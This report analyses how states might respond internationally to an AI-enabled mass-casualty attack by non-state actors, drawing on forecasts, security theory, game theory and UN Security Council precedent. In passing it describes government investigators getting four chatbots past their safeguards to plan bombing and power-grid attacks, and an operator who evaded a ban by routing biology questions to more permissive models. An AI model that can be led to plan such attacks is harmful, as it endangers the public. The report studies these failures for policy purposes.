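# Likely International Responses to an AI-Enabled Mass-Casualty Attack by Non-State Actors

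## The question and the attacks it concerns

In an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack, people acting without any government's authority kill large numbers of others with an ability, speed or scale they would have lacked without artificial intelligence. Political leaders and heads of AI companies have warned of such attacks since 2023. In July 2023, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly increase the number of people able to carry out a large biological attack. The Washington think tank CNAS judged in *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) that AI's effect on that risk had been marginal until then.

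Most of the debate about AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks by non-state actors concerns prevention. How other governments would respond gets less attention, though a response can kill more people than the attack itself. Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, and the wars that followed killed many times more. The central question is whether such an attack would bring rival powers, above all the United States and China, closer together or drive them further apart.

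This report concerns attacks by non-state actors, such as terrorist organisations, cults, criminal gangs and lone individuals. No treaty fixes how many deaths make a "mass-casualty" attack, but a reasonable floor is several hundred, enough that governments far from the scene would have to take a position. AI must also have made a material difference to the attack. Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning the capacity to do harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what they already had. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. A gang that uses AI to shut down forty hospitals in a night, when its members could have managed one without it, has gained a great deal of uplift, while a bomber who asks a chatbot for a train timetable has gained no meaningful uplift. Nobody can rerun an attack without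 the AI, so whether it made a material difference will always be a judgement, and governments will act on what they believe in the first weeks, whatever a court establishes later.

Attacks by states fall outside the definition, and so do accidents in which an AI system causes deaths that no human intended. Both would raise different questions, because other governments could hold the attacking state or the AI's developer responsible. The line between state and non-state actors is less clear in practice. Anthropic's investigators concluded with medium confidence that one surveillance operation in China was the work of a contractor with government clients, not a state organ. A deadly attack by a similar contractor would start a dispute about attribution, the process of establishing who carried out an attack and whether a state backed them.

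### Two reference scenarios

In the first scenario, a small group makes and releases a contagious pathogen, using AI to get past steps it could not have completed otherwise. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* points out that health systems often notice an outbreak only after it has begun to spread. A government may therefore learn of the attack weeks after the release. At that point it would know that doctors in one or more cities have patients with the same alarming illness. Anthropic notes that if the disease already circulates in nature, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

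After a month, laboratories would have the pathogen's genetic sequence, other countries would have cases, and borders would be closing. Officials would be weighing whether the cause was nature, a laboratory accident or an attack, perhaps with a claim of responsibility that they could not verify. After a year, they would have a fair count of the dead. They might have suspects, or they might have nothing. More than four years after COVID-19 appeared, CNAS still listed that pandemic as "perhaps" a laboratory accident. AI's part could well be the last fact to emerge, since police would have to find the attackers' devices or a company would have to find their conversations in its records. If the group ran an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, there may be no company records to search.

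The second scenario is a cyberattack that kills by disabling hospitals, power or water. The damage is visible within hours, before the cause is known. In October 2026 a computer security breakdown led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances, tell people to stay away from its main hospital in Albuquerque and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). The next month doctors at the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, in the French Caribbean, postponed surgeries, suspended some cancer treatments and went back to pen and paper. French officials suspected ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that officials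 were checking whether the intruders had come in through a supplier that hackers had reportedly breached months earlier, and that nobody yet knew who the intruders were.

Neither incident was a mass killing, but the same failure across several dozen hospitals, or a power cut in a cold week, could become one. A month after such an attack, investigators would probably know the route in and the tools used, but the attack's sophistication would no longer help them tell who was behind it. Anthropic's team reached that conclusion about sophistication after finding a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state espionage operator each running campaigns that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. After a year, prosecutors might have names. Statisticians would have only an estimate of the deaths, because most victims would have died of strokes, infections and heart attacks that a working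 hospital might have treated. Governments could still be disputing whether the attackers had safe haven, meaning territory where they could operate because the government there tolerated them or could not stop them.

### How likely such attacks are

The most detailed estimates concern epidemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all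 non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The latter estimate fell to 0.4% when respondents also assumed that companies had blocked "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and that the law required gene-synthesis firms to screen their customers and orders.

Most respondents thought AI would not pass the virology test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025. A second survey, done after that result, gives reason to doubt that the result makes 1.5% the experts' true figure. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a similar event and again got a median of 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold spread, so no single figure should be given much weight.

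A randomised trial by the nonprofit Active Site prompted that survey. It gave 153 novices eight weeks and minimal instruction to complete three core laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. Among those with only internet access, 6.6% finished all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The difference was not statistically significant, and the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, the trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do with models from late 2026. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat trial found that AI users succeeded five times as often as the others.

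None of these figures measures exactly the event at issue. "Human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, which makes the numbers too high, while the 100,000-death threshold leaves out smaller attacks that would still cause an international crisis. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, comes closer to measuring it. The paper puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%. That would rise to 1.0% if AI increased by ten percentage points the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helped them plan its use. The increase is equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies that an average epidemic of this sort would kill roughly 1.4 million people. Eleven outside reviewers arrived at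 similar medians, with wide uncertainty. A steady 1% a year amounts to nearly a one-in-ten chance over a decade.

The evidence for the cyber scenario consists more of incidents than forecasts. Anthropic's account of the eight months to August 2026 includes criminals who broke into an energy company and claimed they could remotely control the current in customers' car chargers. The five biological cases in the account instead involved working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who had hidden where they were or what they were doing. Anthropic did not assert that any of them meant harm, and said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats.

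Official bodies have looked mostly at safeguards and at what known groups are doing. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its investigators posed as ordinary users and got all four chatbots to help plan a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid, according to Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026). The auditors called the plots "viable", according to ABC News's *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The test exposed weak safeguards but did not measure uplift, because someone would still have to carry out the plans, and a patient person with a search engine might have been able to produce some of them. At the United Nations, the acting head of the counter-terrorism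 office said in June that al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates were using AI to recruit and to mobilise resources, neither of which is itself an attack, according to UN News's *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

No known attack clearly met the definition as of early December 2026. The nearest case is the car bombing near the Red Fort in Delhi on 10 November 2025. Indian investigators allege that members of a cell linked to an al-Qaeda offshoot used ChatGPT and YouTube to make explosive devices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *NIA*, a report on the charge sheet. The charge sheet lists 11 dead besides the bomber and 29 injured, The Week (2026) reported; CSIS's *Understanding the Red Fort Attack in New Delhi* gives 12 and 32. Both tolls are far below several hundred. Terrorists also built car bombs for decades before chatbots existed, so the allegation would not show that the attack depended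 on AI, even if a court upheld it.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague has counted at least eleven smaller plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* also cites interviews in which Boko Haram militants told Cambridge researchers that they use chatbots "a lot", including to make their bombs more powerful. A year earlier, *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) described terrorists' adoption of AI as relatively slow. Both accounts may have been accurate when they were written.

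### What states might do, and how to tell unity from rivalry

Governments have a limited set of responses to choose from, and each can bring rivals closer or drive them apart.

| Response | Sign of unity | Sign of hardening rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Condemnation | The major powers back one statement that names the attackers | Rivals publish competing accounts of who did it |
| Binding law | The UN Security Council acts under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter under which it can bind all member states | A permanent member casts a veto, or each bloc writes its own rules |
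| Shared intelligence | Rivals exchange samples, computer logs and names | Governments share with allies only |
| Technology controls | The main AI producers accept the same limits on models and gene synthesis | States aim export bans at one another |
| Sanctions | All major powers freeze the attackers' money | One bloc penalises the other's firms or officials |
| Force | The state where the attackers are consents, or the Council authorises it | A power strikes over a rival's objections |
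| Blame | Governments accept a joint investigation | A government accuses a rival of arming or sheltering the attackers |

Almost every government would send condolences, so "uniting" ought to mean that rivals accept burdens they had refused before the attack, such as handing over secrets or restricting their own companies, and still bear them a year or two later. "Hardening rivalry" means that they take new measures against each other and give the attack as the reason. The comparison has to be with relations just before the attack, because two powers already growing more hostile would have imposed some new sanctions anyway. Both outcomes can occur in the same week. For example, Washington and Beijing could vote for the same resolution against bioterrorism while each bars the other's scientists from its laboratories.

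### The record since 2001 as a guide

Discussion of how states would respond usually starts from the fifteen years after September 2001.

- September 2001: Al-Qaeda attacks the United States. Seventeen days later the Security Council adopts Resolution 1373, which obliges all states to criminalise terrorist financing and deny terrorists safe haven.
- October 2001: The United States and Britain go to war in Afghanistan, whose Taliban rulers had sheltered al-Qaeda.
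- March 2003: A US-led coalition invades Iraq against the opposition of France, Russia and China.
- April 2004: The Council adopts Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.
- April 2010: President Obama hosts the first of four Nuclear Security Summits.
- September 2014: The United States and Arab partners begin bombing Islamic State in Syria. Russia starts its own air campaign there a year later, in support of the Syrian government.
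- April 2016: The last Nuclear Security Summit ends in Washington. Russia has stayed away.

This record is appealing as a precedent because non-state attackers killed thousands of people in a morning, and within three years governments had tried almost every response in the table. Often the same states cooperated on one matter and quarrelled over another. But much of the record follows from a single attack on the strongest country in the world, and conditions have changed since.

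In 2001 no other country was as powerful as the United States, and other powers had strong reasons to go along with what it wanted. A country attacked today would face several powers able to refuse its requests, and it might be China, India or a small state with little leverage.

Private firms make the technology and may hold the best evidence. Anthropic says AI providers can see threats in the use of their models that governments and international bodies cannot. A president who wanted to know soon after an attack whether a chatbot had helped the attackers would have to ask a company, perhaps one in a rival's jurisdiction.

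Software is also harder to contain than the materials of earlier weapons, such as enriched uranium, which guards can count and lock up. When Anthropic banned a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models, the operator returned within days and later routed biology questions to more permissive models. An open-weight model is even harder to withdraw, since every copy works as well as the original. Control of AI is therefore a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The experts in the 2025 survey thought that closed weights, jailbreak safeguards and gene-synthesis screening could together bring the risk of an epidemic almost back to its original level, but a rule on closed weights fails if one country with a capable model declines to adopt it.

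## What theories of security and cooperation predict

A government that had refused a rule on closed weights might accept one after an attack, depending largely on how its leaders described what had happened. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue becomes a security matter only when leaders present it as an existential threat and win acceptance for exceptional measures, a process they called securitization.

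### How leaders turn an attack into an emergency

The process has four steps:

1. A speaker with authority, usually a head of government, declares that something threatens survival.
2. The speaker names what is in danger, which the theory calls the "referent object". It may be the nation, a way of life or the international order.
3. An audience, such as a parliament, the public or an ally, accepts the claim or rejects it.
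4. If the audience accepts, the government can do things that ordinary politics would have ruled out, such as going to war or detaining people without trial.

The theory treats the declaration as a "speech act", a use of words that performs an action as well as describing something. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives the 1998 book's examples: betting, promising and naming a ship.

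In *Emergency measures?*, McDonald (2024) traces this sequence after 11 September 2001. President Bush declared a war against terrorism that would need "every tool in our arsenal". The threat was to the United States, its citizens and the wider international order. Public support for military action in Afghanistan came close to 90% in October 2001, and Congress voted overwhelmingly for war there and, a year later, in Iraq. Besides the two wars, the exceptional measures included wider surveillance, new border controls and a new Department of Homeland Security. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat worried about becoming a victim of terrorism was 24% in 2000, and it was still above 40% throughout the decade before McDonald wrote.

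McDonald cites Richard Jackson, a scholar of counter-terrorism, who argued that Bush could have called the September 11 attacks a crime, as American officials commonly did with attacks by white domestic terrorists. That would have made war in Afghanistan less likely, and war in Iraq even less likely.

It is hard to prove that the speeches mattered, though. Al-Qaeda had just killed thousands of people on live television, and Americans might have wanted a war whatever their president said. McDonald concedes this, and also that nobody has settled how much support counts as acceptance or whether silence is enough. The theory also does little to explain why leaders pick one threat and neglect another. McDonald considers climate change far more dangerous than terrorism, and attributes most of the difference in how leaders treated the two to what those leaders already believed.

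Those prior beliefs could have an unusually strong influence on the response to an AI-enabled attack, because a president could blame the same attack on the attackers, on AI itself, or on the country whose company trained the model. The first description leads to a manhunt, the second to limits on everyone's models, and the third to sanctions on a rival.

### When many states accept the same threat

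Buzan and Wæver extended securitization theory beyond single countries in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations* (2009). In macrosecuritization, many states accept one threat as more important than all their others. Buzan and Wæver proposed four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror.

A claim of that size has to appeal to people of different nationalities. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* lists the four kinds of appeal that Buzan and Wæver identified. Leaders can offer an ideology open to everyone, such as communism, assert the superiority of one group, as the Nazis did, warn of a danger to the international order, including state sovereignty, or warn of a physical danger to humanity or the planet. Terrorism best fits the third kind. An engineered epidemic would fit both the third and the fourth, so warnings about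 it have a broader potential audience than warnings about al-Qaeda had.

Governments also have selfish reasons to join an international response. Vuori explains that a ruler fighting a local enemy can give that fight worldwide importance by describing the enemy as part of the global threat. Early agreement is therefore weak evidence of unity, because each government may have a different enemy in mind.

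In *Will the 'global war on terrorism' be the new Cold War?*, Buzan (2006) asked whether terrorism could organise world politics as the Cold War had. At first this looked possible. By Vuori's account, Washington won wide participation from allies, competitors and even enemies. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq then exposed the limits of American dominance, and torture and surveillance damaged the United States' reputation even among its allies. In Indonesia, the war on terrorism never took hold as anti-communism had, though its promoters also tried to fit it to local traditions.

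Buzan asked whether the war on terrorism would become the new Cold War. It did not, because rivalry between great powers returned and replaced terrorism as the top threat. *The American securitization of China and Russia* (2019) reports that in 2015 US officials began presenting the two countries as an existential threat. According to Kot's interview with him, *Barry Buzan*, Buzan argued in 2024 that the idea of cold wars describes the present international system.

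### Why great powers rarely unite for humanity's sake

The scholar Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. He called this pattern "macrosecuritization failure" in his dissertation, according to the abstract reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. In such a failure, someone with standing to speak warns of a threat to humanity and proposes extraordinary action that could remove it, but states do too little.

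Sears looked at ten cases and studied three in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The 2024 essay *Against Aschenbrenner* lists all ten and counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six are the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the "climate emergency", biodiversity loss, and AI.

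Sears's explanation is that no world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Within each power, two camps describe the danger differently. One sees the technology as a threat to everyone and favors mutual restraint, a view Sears called humanity securitization. The other, national securitization, sees a threat to the nation from a rival who may get the technology first, and favors getting ahead. Which camp prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each camp has at home, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

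The history of atomic weapons shows the part leaders play in this. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work. A summary of the paper, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, notes that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control of atomic energy. Harry Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances had formed around the bomb, and removing it had become hard.

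One reason for caution about the theory is that great-power agreement is nearly the definition of success, so it explains little by itself. The theory's explanatory power comes mostly from the three conditions, which an observer can check in advance. Another reason is that the number of successes depends on how strictly success is defined. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) judges that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. The biological weapons treaty was only a partial success, since the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme.

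A terrorist attack also differs from most of Sears's cases because the great powers wanted the bomb and the industries that burn coal and oil, but none of them wants a terrorist epidemic. His account therefore leaves room for quick agreement against the attackers, but gives little reason to expect that agreement to extend to AI, which Washington and Beijing both want very much. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes a barely controlled AI race between the two. An attack could change what their leaders believe about the technology, which is one of Sears's three conditions, but it would not settle the balance of power.

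Some scholars doubt that the language of existential threat helps governments cooperate. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that cooperation lasts longer when governments manage AI as a risk than when they treat it as a threat. Vuori found something similar in the campaign that led to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, where arguments about human suffering appear to have worked better than warnings about the end of civilisation. In *Existential security*, a reply to an earlier article by Sears, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether policy based on existential threats would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Chinese or Russian officials would probably ask the same question about an American plan to protect the world from dangerous AI.

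### Two games about who does the work

Even if every government agreed about the threat, each would still have to decide how much to spend on it. Daniel Arce and Todd Sandler's *Counterterrorism* (2005) and Walter Enders and Sandler's *The Political Economy of Terrorism* (2006) use game theory to study that decision. Both point out that attacking a terrorist group makes every potential target safer, including countries that did not help, while guarding one's own airports can send the attackers to another country. Governments therefore tend to do too little to attack terrorist groups and too much to guard their own targets.

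In a simple model, two countries face the same terrorist group. Each campaign against the group gives both countries a benefit of 4, but the country that mounts it loses 6. If both fight, each gains 8, loses 6 and comes out 2 ahead.

| | B fights | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A fights** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −2, B gets 4 |
| **A stays out** | A gets 4, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

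Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it stays out, and the same is true for B. So neither fights and both get nothing, although both would have preferred to fight together (the top-left box).

If the terrorists attack A, each campaign becomes worth 10 to A, while B's payoffs stay the same. A will then fight even alone, because it nets 4 (10 minus 6) rather than nothing. B still does better by staying out, which gives it 4 instead of 2. But if B joined, A would gain another 10 and B would lose only 2, so A can afford to offer B aid, weapons, trade or silence on some matter that B cares about. Much of what looks like solidarity after an attack may be B's cooperation in return for such offers.

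In the second game, two countries each choose strict or lax controls on their AI models. Adopting strict controls lowers a country's payoff by 2. The controls add 6 in safety to each country's payoff if both adopt them and nothing if either does not, because terrorists will use the lax country's models.

| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 0 |
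| **A lax** | A gets 0, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Here, neither A nor B gains by leaving strict controls to the other. Each does best to match the other's choice, so the outcome is stable whether both are strict or both are lax. Which outcome they reach depends on trust. A does better with strict controls if it thinks the chance that B will comply is greater than one in three, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 6 just offsets the 2 it gives up by adopting them.

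That level of trust is modest, but the trust required in each country rises quickly with the number of countries. With ten countries, A needs a better than one-in-three chance that all nine others will comply. If their decisions are independent, each must be about 89% likely to do so. Doubt about a single country can undo the arrangement, even when every country wants it to work.

The first game fits a military campaign, in which one strong state can do most of the fighting. The second fits AI safeguards better, because control of AI is a weakest-link problem. Neither fit is perfect. A military campaign can fail because a single government offers safe haven. And if models from the country with the weakest controls are a year behind the best, strict controls elsewhere still usefully delay attackers' access to new capabilities by a year.

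The safeguards game also assumes that every country values safety above its cost. If strict controls cost B 7 instead of 2, perhaps because its companies depend on revenue from open models, B will refuse them however much it trusts A. A could still cover B's loss of 1 out of its own gain of 4. Rich countries routinely make such payments to poor ones, but payments of this kind between the United States and China are difficult to imagine.

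Free-riding is again a problem in preparing for an attack that gets past the safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points out that everyone benefits from such preparation, while the burden falls on those who slow development or pay for standby capacity. The paper also cites experiments in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players do not know the threshold for catastrophe, even if they want to cooperate and understand the stakes. An attack would remove some of that uncertainty by proving that AI can help to kill on a large scale, but governments would still not know which future model would make the next attack easier.

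### What a rival stands to gain

In both games each country cares only about its own score. Realists think governments also care about who gains more, because no authority stands above states to protect them and a rival's gain today may become military strength tomorrow.

Joseph Grieco expressed the idea as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). A state's satisfaction with a deal is *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much it minds falling behind. *k* is near zero between close allies and large between enemies.

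Suppose a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would bring country A a gain of 5 and country B a gain of only 3, because B's companies depend more on publishing. B values the deal at its own gain minus *k* times the gap between the two gains. If *k* is 1, the deal is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to B, and B accepts. If *k* is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 4 = −1, and B rejects it even though it would make B safer. B rejects the deal whenever *k* is above 1.5.

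An attack might still leave B unwilling to sign. If it doubles what the ban is worth to each side, the gains become 10 and 6, the gap also doubles, and with a *k* of 2 the deal's value to B falls to −2. But if it adds the same amount to both sides, say 4, the gains become 9 and 7, the deal is worth 3 to B, and B signs. So the realist argument, though usually pessimistic, implies that an attack could make a deal possible if it frightens rivals equally. An epidemic that crosses borders is more likely to do that than a cyberattack on one country's hospitals.

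Even a fair agreement can fail if states suspect each other of cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that some governments may see a strategic benefit in breaking an AI agreement, so each side needs ways to check on the other. The options it describes include inspectors in data centres and devices on chips that report the chips' location. Realists would also see inspectors as possible spies. If a rival proposes inspections in the week after an attack, it will seem to be using the emergency as cover for seeking an advantage it had wanted for years, and sometimes that suspicion will be correct.

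An official could present an attack as one more reason to get ahead of China, using arguments that already exist. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* holds that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a matter of national security and that the United States "must win". *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such writing helps to bring about the race it describes, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Those counts are weak evidence that the writing has this effect.

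Realism also fits some cases poorly. The treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons and on biological weapons both date from the Cold War, when *k* was presumably high. A realist can reply that the nuclear treaty preserved the superpowers' advantage over other states and that the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors. These replies are fair, but they imply that bitter rivals can reach agreements when the terms suit both.

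### How long attention lasts

The theories so far do not consider how responses to a disaster change over time. Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, studied what he called focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997) and *Lessons of Disaster* (2006). These are sudden, rare and harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same moment. Birkland found that they push an issue up the agenda for a while before attention fades. Policy change is more likely where an organised group of experts already has proposals, because officials under pressure turn to proposals that are ready.

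A cyberattack that shut down dozens of hospitals would fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. An epidemic might not, because by the time anyone established AI's role, the public might have moved on to the economy or the next election.

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions requires crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, "emerged from the shadows of Hiroshima and Nagasaki". These examples include only crises that produced institutions, so they make the pattern look more reliable than it is. The crises were also far larger than the attacks considered here, and the institutions could be slow to follow. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombings.

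Attention to AI safety has already risen and fallen once without an attack. Chesterman recalls that the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England was about AI safety, but that its successor two years later replaced "safety" with "AI Action" and struck many attendees as a trade show. He adds that by mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity after the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of changing governments' calculations. A demonstration of what a model can do may therefore have some of the same effect on governments as a disaster.

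Mengesha notes that many AI governance researchers expect governments to accept strict and costly rules only after a "warning shot", a harmful incident or near miss that could prompt them to act. He thinks it unwise to wait for one, because people who have never planned together would be holding critical conversations for the first time during a crisis. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in a given scenario. Nuclear safety and public health already have duties to notify and standing channels for doing so, but these took decades to build, and AI would need them before its first disaster.

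Whether a warning shot would bring countries together depends on what people conclude from it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses that governments might take. It rates the danger of misuse as high if governments leave AI companies largely alone, as most did when it was written, and as low under the other three: an internationally agreed halt to dangerous AI development, an American national project to control AI alone, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. But it rates the danger of war as low only under the agreed halt, and as high under both the national project and the standoff. Barnett and Scher work for an institute that favours a halt, so others might score the options differently. Still, their ratings imply that fear of terrorists gives governments a reason to stop leaving AI alone but no particular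 reason to choose a treaty over a race, which discussions of warning shots tend to overlook. Birkland's findings suggest that if export bans are the measures already drafted when an attack happens, governments will pass those.

### What to look for after an attack

The first year would test the theories better than the first week. The realist account would look weaker if rivals handed over laboratory samples and company records, or accepted controls that hurt them more than their competitor. Sears's account would look weaker if the great powers agreed on strict limits for AI while the balance of power was still shifting. The free-riding model would look weaker if many countries contributed heavily to a campaign from which they gained little, and Birkland's account would look weaker if governments adopted strict new rules that nobody had drafted before the attack.

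| Theory | First week | First year | First decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securitization | Leaders of the attacked country declare an existential threat and name an enemy | Public and parliament accept exceptional measures | Many emergency powers stay in force, and so does much of the fear |
| Macrosecuritization, with Sears's explanation | Many governments adopt the same description of the threat | Great powers agree about the attackers but treat AI as a matter of national advantage | Rivalry regains first place; at best a partial treaty survives |
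| Collective action | Offers of help outnumber firm commitments | The attacked country does most of the fighting and pays for its partners' help; AI safeguards spread only among countries that trust each other | Partners drift away; safeguards are as good as those of the laxest capable country |
| Realism | Rivals send condolences and keep their evidence to themselves | Each proposes controls that would cost the other more | Agreements last only where gains are even and each side can check |
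| Focusing events | Attention peaks, sooner for a cyberattack than for an epidemic | Governments adopt proposals that experts or officials already had ready | Attention fades; further change waits for another shock |

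## The Security Council's laws against terrorism and weapons proliferation

Birkland's point about ready-made proposals also applies to the UN Security Council. The Council adopted its broadest law on terrorism seventeen days after 11 September 2001. It could act that quickly partly because diplomats had already written much of the text for a treaty. A resolution passes if at least nine of the Council's fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) votes against it. No other body can bind every government at once, so the Council's laws on terrorism in 2001 and on weapons in 2004 are the best guide to what a legal response to an AI-enabled attack might look like.

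### Two resolutions in seventeen days

On 12 September 2001 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1368. It condemned the attacks, called on all states to help bring the perpetrators, organisers and sponsors to justice, and warned that anyone who had harboured them would be held accountable. It also recognised the right of self-defence, which the United States invoked when it went to war in Afghanistan. But the resolution only "called on" states to act, which in Council resolutions is a request, so it gave governments no new legal duty.

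Resolution 1373 did create duties. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting opened at 10.50 p.m. on 28 September and closed three minutes later with another unanimous vote. Members had settled the text in private. They invoked Chapter VII and used the verb "decides", which makes an instruction binding, to require every state to:

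- make it a crime to provide or collect money for terrorist acts, and freeze terrorists' funds without delay
- deny safe haven, and stop anyone from using its territory to plan attacks on other countries
- stop the supply of weapons to terrorists
- treat terrorist acts as serious crimes, with punishments to match
- warn other states of attacks, and control borders and travel documents
- give other states "the greatest measure of assistance" in criminal investigations of the financing or support of terrorism, including help in obtaining evidence.

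For other matters the Council went back to "calls upon". It asked states to join the existing treaties and to speed up the exchange of operational information, including about terrorists' use of communications technology and the threat of their acquiring weapons of mass destruction. Sharing most kinds of intelligence therefore stayed largely voluntary, although freezing a suspect's bank account became compulsory.

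After an AI-enabled attack, a prosecutor could cite the clause on evidence to seek a chatbot's records from a company abroad. The company's government could reply that the clause covers evidence in a state's possession, which excludes a private firm's logs, and nobody has yet had to settle whether that reading is correct.

The Security Council took the core crime in Resolution 1373 from the central provision of a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing. In September 2001, only four countries had ratified that treaty and it was not yet in force, but the resolution made the provision binding on all states.

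Acting quickly is riskier when the Council names a culprit. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people, it adopted Resolution 1530, which blamed the Basque separatist group ETA at Spain's urging. The bombers turned out to be jihadists. Resolutions 1368 and 1373 had not named a culprit, and a Council that met the day after an AI-enabled attack would also be wise not to name one.

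### Fifteen governments legislating for the rest

Aita (2001) reported in *UN Security Council Enacts New Measures Against Terrorism* that the American ambassador, John Negroponte, called Resolution 1373 "unprecedented", and lawyers agreed with him. The Council's earlier binding orders had dealt with particular cases, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 or the Taliban's sheltering of Osama bin Laden in 1999. Resolution 1373 laid down general rules, as a parliament does, and it named no country and had no end date.

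Paul Szasz, a former UN lawyer, described the change in *The Security Council Starts Legislating* (2002) and mostly supported it. Treaties take years to negotiate and bind only the countries that join, and he thought the Council could fill the gap if it used its new power with care. Matthew Happold argued in *Security Council Resolution 1373 and the Constitution of the United Nations* (2003) that the UN Charter lets the Council deal with specific threats but not make general rules that last indefinitely.

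The argument is political as well as legal. States normally make international law by agreeing to it, but here fifteen governments wrote rules for 174 others. Any of the five permanent members can veto a new rule or the repeal of an existing one, so a law without an end date may last as long as one of them wants it to.

Defenders reply that every member consented in advance. Under Article 25 of the Charter, states promise to carry out the Council's decisions. Article 41 lets the Council choose measures short of force, and its list of examples is plainly open-ended. Stefan Talmon, in *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), accepted that the Council may legislate, but only in response to a real threat to international peace and with duties proportionate to that threat. He added that a law most states reject will not work anyway.

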